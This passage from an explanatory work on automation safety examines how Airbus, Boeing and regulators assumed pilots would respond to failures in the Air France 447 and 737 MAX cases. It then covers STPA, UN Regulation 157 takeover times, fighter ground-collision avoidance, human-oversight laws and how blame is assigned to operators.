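### Lost airspeed data

Airbus rated a sudden drop in several measured airspeeds as "major". According to the BEA, this rating relied on there being a procedure for it and crew training in that procedure.

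Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines told Airbus about 16 incidents in cruise in which water or ice had probably blocked at least two probes. Nine of them happened in 2008. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had operated as designed, and did not change the failure's rating. It did not have to notify the European regulator, EASA, of failures with that rating. EASA learned of the newer cases only in September 2008, after the airline Air Caraïbes wrote to the French authorities about two of its own flights and said it was replacing its probes.

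EASA then reviewed the problem with Airbus, but neither could explain the increase in 2008. On 30 March 2009, two months before Air France 447 crashed, EASA confirmed the major rating and left replacing the probes optional.

This review was weak because its rating depended on what crews did, but Airbus mainly checked how the equipment behaved. The BEA found that the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities all considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. They missed that crews repeatedly failed to use the procedure.

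Airbus had some grounds for confidence. After earlier incidents, the French authorities had made it replace some older probes and add steps for pilots to memorise, and its own tests for new probes were stricter than the regulations required. The sixteen safe outcomes are also evidence, but they are compatible with a crash in as many as one in six such incidents, far more than one in 10,000.

There was also older evidence from another manufacturer's aircraft, a Birgenair Boeing 757 that crashed into the sea in 1996 after a blocked probe gave the captain a false high airspeed. The autopilot raised the nose, and the crew received overspeed and stall warnings at the same time. The commission of inquiry recommended a specific warning for unreliable airspeed, a type of warning the Air France crew lacked 13 years later.

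### What the pilots had to do

The BEA described the crew response that the safety case relied on. The pilot flying had to regain manual control while the other pilot monitored the flight path. They then had to identify the airspeed problem and apply the right procedure within a limited time. If the stall warning sounded, they were expected to react within a few seconds.

For the crew to respond as the design assumed, the signs of the problem had to stand out and the displays had to identify it. The crew also had to know the memorised steps and have enough information to understand the situation. On Flight 447, the autopilot alarm was much more noticeable than the false airspeeds, and no message identified the cause. The design therefore failed to meet at least two of these conditions before either pilot made a mistake.

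Certification rules assume a crew with ordinary skills and suitable training, but the BEA found that there was no method for checking whether a training programme was suitable. It concluded that the accident did not support the assumptions about crew behaviour behind the "major" rating. Confirming the rating would take more study of how crews responded in service, the BEA said, though it did not call the rating wrong.

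After the accident, EASA's test pilots tried multiple blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the rating. This is good evidence that a skilled pilot can handle the failure, but weak evidence that an airline crew can handle it at night when they don't expect it, because a test pilot assessing a failure can't be surprised by it in the same way.

### When both defences fail together

On paper, a crew provides two defences against a failure like this. They keep the aircraft under control, and they diagnose the problem and find the right procedure. The chance of losing both is:

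*P(both fail) = P(control fails) × P(diagnosis fails, given that control has failed)*

If a crew loses control once in 100 times and fails to diagnose the problem once in 100 times, and the two failures are independent, both happen together once in 10,000 times. But if a crew that has lost control also fails to diagnose the problem half the time, both happen together once in 200 times, even though neither failure is much more common overall.

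The BEA argued that controlling the aircraft and diagnosing the problem are linked, and called their joint failure a "common failure mode". On Flight 447, the climb and the roll took up attention the pilots needed for diagnosis, and without a diagnosis they did not see why they had to stop climbing. The written procedure could not help because they first had to recognise that it applied. Bainbridge had described a similar problem for plant operators, whose own corrections can hide the original fault.

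This is a more serious criticism than saying the crew were badly trained, because it means a designer cannot count "the pilot will fly the aircraft" and "the pilot will find the checklist" as separate layers of protection. Drivers face the same problem when they have to steer around an obstacle while working out why the car has stopped steering.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added MCAS, software that moved the tailplane to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

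Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, pilots had to turn off the electric trim with a separate pair of cutout switches.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, one angle-of-attack sensor read too high, by about 20 degrees on the first and 59 on the second. MCAS, a flight-control function, responded to the false reading as its designers had specified. The pilots had to stop an automated system that kept acting, as Patriot crews do in automatic mode.

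Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major hazard. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions about pilots that Boeing used in its assessment.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the problem and can counter it with normal control movements | Both crews countered the movement, but it kept coming back |
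| They need no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level |
| They act immediately to remove the extra force on the controls | The Ethiopian captain only partly reversed the first movement |
| They follow the procedure they have memorised | Neither crew started it during the first movement |

The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, with the aircraft still trimmed nose-down. Judging by the data, electric trim was back on about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

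### How Boeing tested its assumptions

Boeing tested how pilots responded in a simulator by moving the tailplane at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the force on the column.

The engineers did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the unwanted trim. On the accident flights, the same reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes, with alerts for both disagreements. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to assess how pilots responded to unwanted trim, whatever its cause. Testing one effect at a time is a reasonable way to measure whether a pilot is strong enough to counter it, but it cannot show whether the pilot will recognise it amid several alarms or deal with it first.

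Boeing based its assumptions on official guidance. In a guide to flight testing, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately to reduce the force on the controls, and so to treat high forces as brief. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in a statement that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected.

Boeing had some evidence against the usual assumption that pilots would respond in about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. After that test, Boeing should have asked how many airline pilots would take as long.

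The best argument in Boeing's defence is that a different crew survived the same failure on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. They had the same false reading and the same shaking column, and they used the cutout switches and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand. But they used the switches only after several nose-down movements, and the captain turned the electric trim back on once before leaving it off. The flight therefore does not support the assumption that crews would respond immediately.

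Telling pilots about the problem was not enough either. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the symptoms and instructing pilots to leave the switches off after using them. The Ethiopian accident happened four months later. Boeing's redesign relied less on the crew. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

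### The rules since 2019

The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could set off. It also asked for proven methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and for systems that show a crew which action to take first.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that, as summarised in FAA (2021), bars the agency from approving a new or amended aircraft design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The law does not specify a number of seconds, and the requirement is hard to enforce without an agreed way to measure response times.

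Progress on that has been slow. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry described the existing methods for assessing human error as unsatisfactory. Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. In October 2024, an advisory subcommittee still saw an "urgent need" for evidence on how alerts should direct a crew's attention and pressed the agency to begin the research (FAA, 2024).

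The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 2024, is a larger change to the safety rules, but it mainly addresses a different weakness. It limits the chance of a catastrophe from two failures when one of them may have gone unnoticed for more than one flight. It would help more when a backup has failed unnoticed than when a crew faces one failure and six alarms.

Manufacturers have developed some methods of their own. GAMA (2023), a review by an association of aircraft makers, made 15 recommendations after the 737 MAX accidents, including some on pilot response time. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists two later voluntary guides, one from December 2024 on predicting crew errors and one from December 2025 on choosing representative pilots for tests. The second guide addresses the problem that a test pilot's response is a poor estimate of an average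 pilot's.

### Hazards without a broken part

In a traditional safety assessment, analysts start with a component and ask what happens if it fails. They can therefore miss accidents in which every component works. Nancy Leveson, who helped to analyse the MD-88 incident, developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find such hazards. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller (a person or a computer) sends commands to a process and receives information about it. The analyst then asks how each command could be dangerous, whether or not anything has broken.

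For a partially automated car approaching a stationary lorry, for example, the hazard is getting too close to stop. Both the software and the driver can command the brakes, and analysts using STPA look for four kinds of unsafe command.

| Braking command | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Its rules exclude stationary vehicles at this speed | The driver expects the car to brake |
| Given when it is dangerous | It brakes hard for an overpass, with traffic close behind | The driver brakes hard after mistaking a shadow for an obstacle |
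| Too early or too late | It waits until the camera and radar agree | The driver waits to see whether the car will slow down |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | It stops braking when the driver touches the accelerator | The driver releases the pedal, thinking the car has taken over |

The next step is to ask why each command might occur. Even if no component has failed, the driver may wait because the car has slowed for traffic all day and its display shows that the system is on but not whether it has detected the lorry.

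The analyst turns each explanation into a requirement. For example, the car must show which vehicles it is responding to, or must not offer hands-free driving at speeds where it ignores stopped vehicles. The second requirement is stronger because it works even if the driver is not looking at the display.

STPA does not estimate how likely any of these events is, so it cannot show that a remedy is worth its cost. The analyst has to add the time budget separately. The results also depend on who does the analysis, and the right control loop is much easier to draw after a crash.

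For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards from functions that work as intended but are inadequate for the situation, and from misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a car's electronics. Both kinds of hazard in ISO 21448 are relevant to the BlueCruise crashes. Ford knew that the cruise control could not respond to stopped vehicles at motorway speeds, and a driver looking at a screen is foreseeable misuse.

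Under this standard, engineers try to make known hazardous situations safer and to discover unknown ones through analysis and testing. No amount of testing can show that they have found every one. The manufacturer largely decides how much remaining risk to accept, and the standard does not become law unless a regulator adopts it.

### Ten seconds and a fallback

UN Regulation 157 does set a time for the handover. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which do all the driving on motorways and let the driver look away from the road. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h.

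When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a request that the regulation calls a transition demand. The warning must become more insistent within four seconds, and the car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before it begins to slow, but it can act sooner after a severe failure.

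Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time in simulator studies, but some drivers take longer, so the fallback matters more than the time allowed. The designer no longer has to assume that every driver will respond, because the car can take a safe action if one does not.

The car also needs to handle emergencies alone because of the distances involved. At 130 km/h it covers 361 m in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the usual limit for the fallback, takes another 163 m. The car would need more than 520 m of warning, which is possible for the end of a mapped motorway but not for a lorry that its sensors detect at 200 m. The regulation therefore requires the system to brake or steer by itself when a collision is imminent.

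This makes such systems expensive and restricts where they can operate. The fallback can also leave a car stopped in a lane open to traffic. The regulation does not cover partial automation such as BlueCruise.

### Acting instead of alerting

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground while unconscious from high acceleration, disoriented or concentrating on a target, and a warning may not help them. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have therefore carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system that can take control. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment when the aircraft can still avoid the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

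An automatic system also gives fewer false alarms. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 250 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, so it loses 125 m of height every second. A 5 g pull-up takes about 210 m of height. An automatic system can start the pull-up just above that height, but a warning that gives the pilot two seconds to respond has to sound 250 m higher. Pilots who often fly low would hear that warning during many safe manoeuvres and might learn to ignore it.

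The designers of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions, and the pilot can override it. The system works because the danger is easy to define and one manoeuvre nearly always helps. It depends on accurate maps and navigation, and it cannot recover an aircraft that is too slow to pull up. An airliner could not routinely pull 5 g with passengers on board, and a car that swerves may hit someone else. MCAS is also a warning, because it too activated without a pilot's command, but did so on data from one faulty sensor.

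### Laws on human oversight

Legislators have begun to set general requirements for human oversight of automated systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it safely.

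As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates until as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety laws, and the Act excludes military systems.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing, for training, and for displays that operators can readily understand. In weapons that fire under an operator's supervision, the operator must be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

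Neither document sets a time budget. The directive comes closer because it specifies what the operator has to prevent, but a manufacturer could satisfy the wording of either with a stop button that operators have no time to press. No single time budget would make sense for systems as different as recruitment software and missile defence. Legislators could instead require each developer to state how long a person has to intervene, how long people actually take, and what happens if they do nothing.

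### Who takes the blame

A vague duty to oversee a machine can also determine who is blamed when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people tend to hold the nearest operator responsible for a system that the operator had little control over. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447.

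The Tempe crash partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet Uber's engineers had written software that kept losing track of the pedestrian's path, and its managers had removed the second operator.

One objection to blaming the design is that operators have duties too. The Uber operator was watching a television programme when she was being paid to watch the road. Airline captains accept legal responsibility for their flights, and passengers rely on them to take it seriously. If investigators always blamed the design, operators would have less reason to stay alert, which would make automation more dangerous.

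Elish's argument is about whether operators' share of the blame matches their share of control, so it can hold even when they are partly at fault. The time an operator had to act gives a rough way to judge this. The Tempe operator would probably have had time to act if she had been looking, so it was fair to hold her partly responsible. The Comair pilots had about two seconds after the autopilot's alarm, and it would be unreasonable to blame them for failing to recover in that time. The operator's share of the blame does not settle the company's or the regulator's share in either case.

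In May 2026 the Paris court of appeal reached the opposite conclusion on Air France 447, holding Airbus and Air France "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. But a company can be guilty of negligence without being the only cause, and "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's simulation, which showed that the pilot's own stick movements produced the climb.

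The ruling shows that human operators do not always take the blame, although the pilots were dead and no court could have tried them. It is a weak deterrent. According to The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case*, the fines amounted to a few minutes of either company's revenue.
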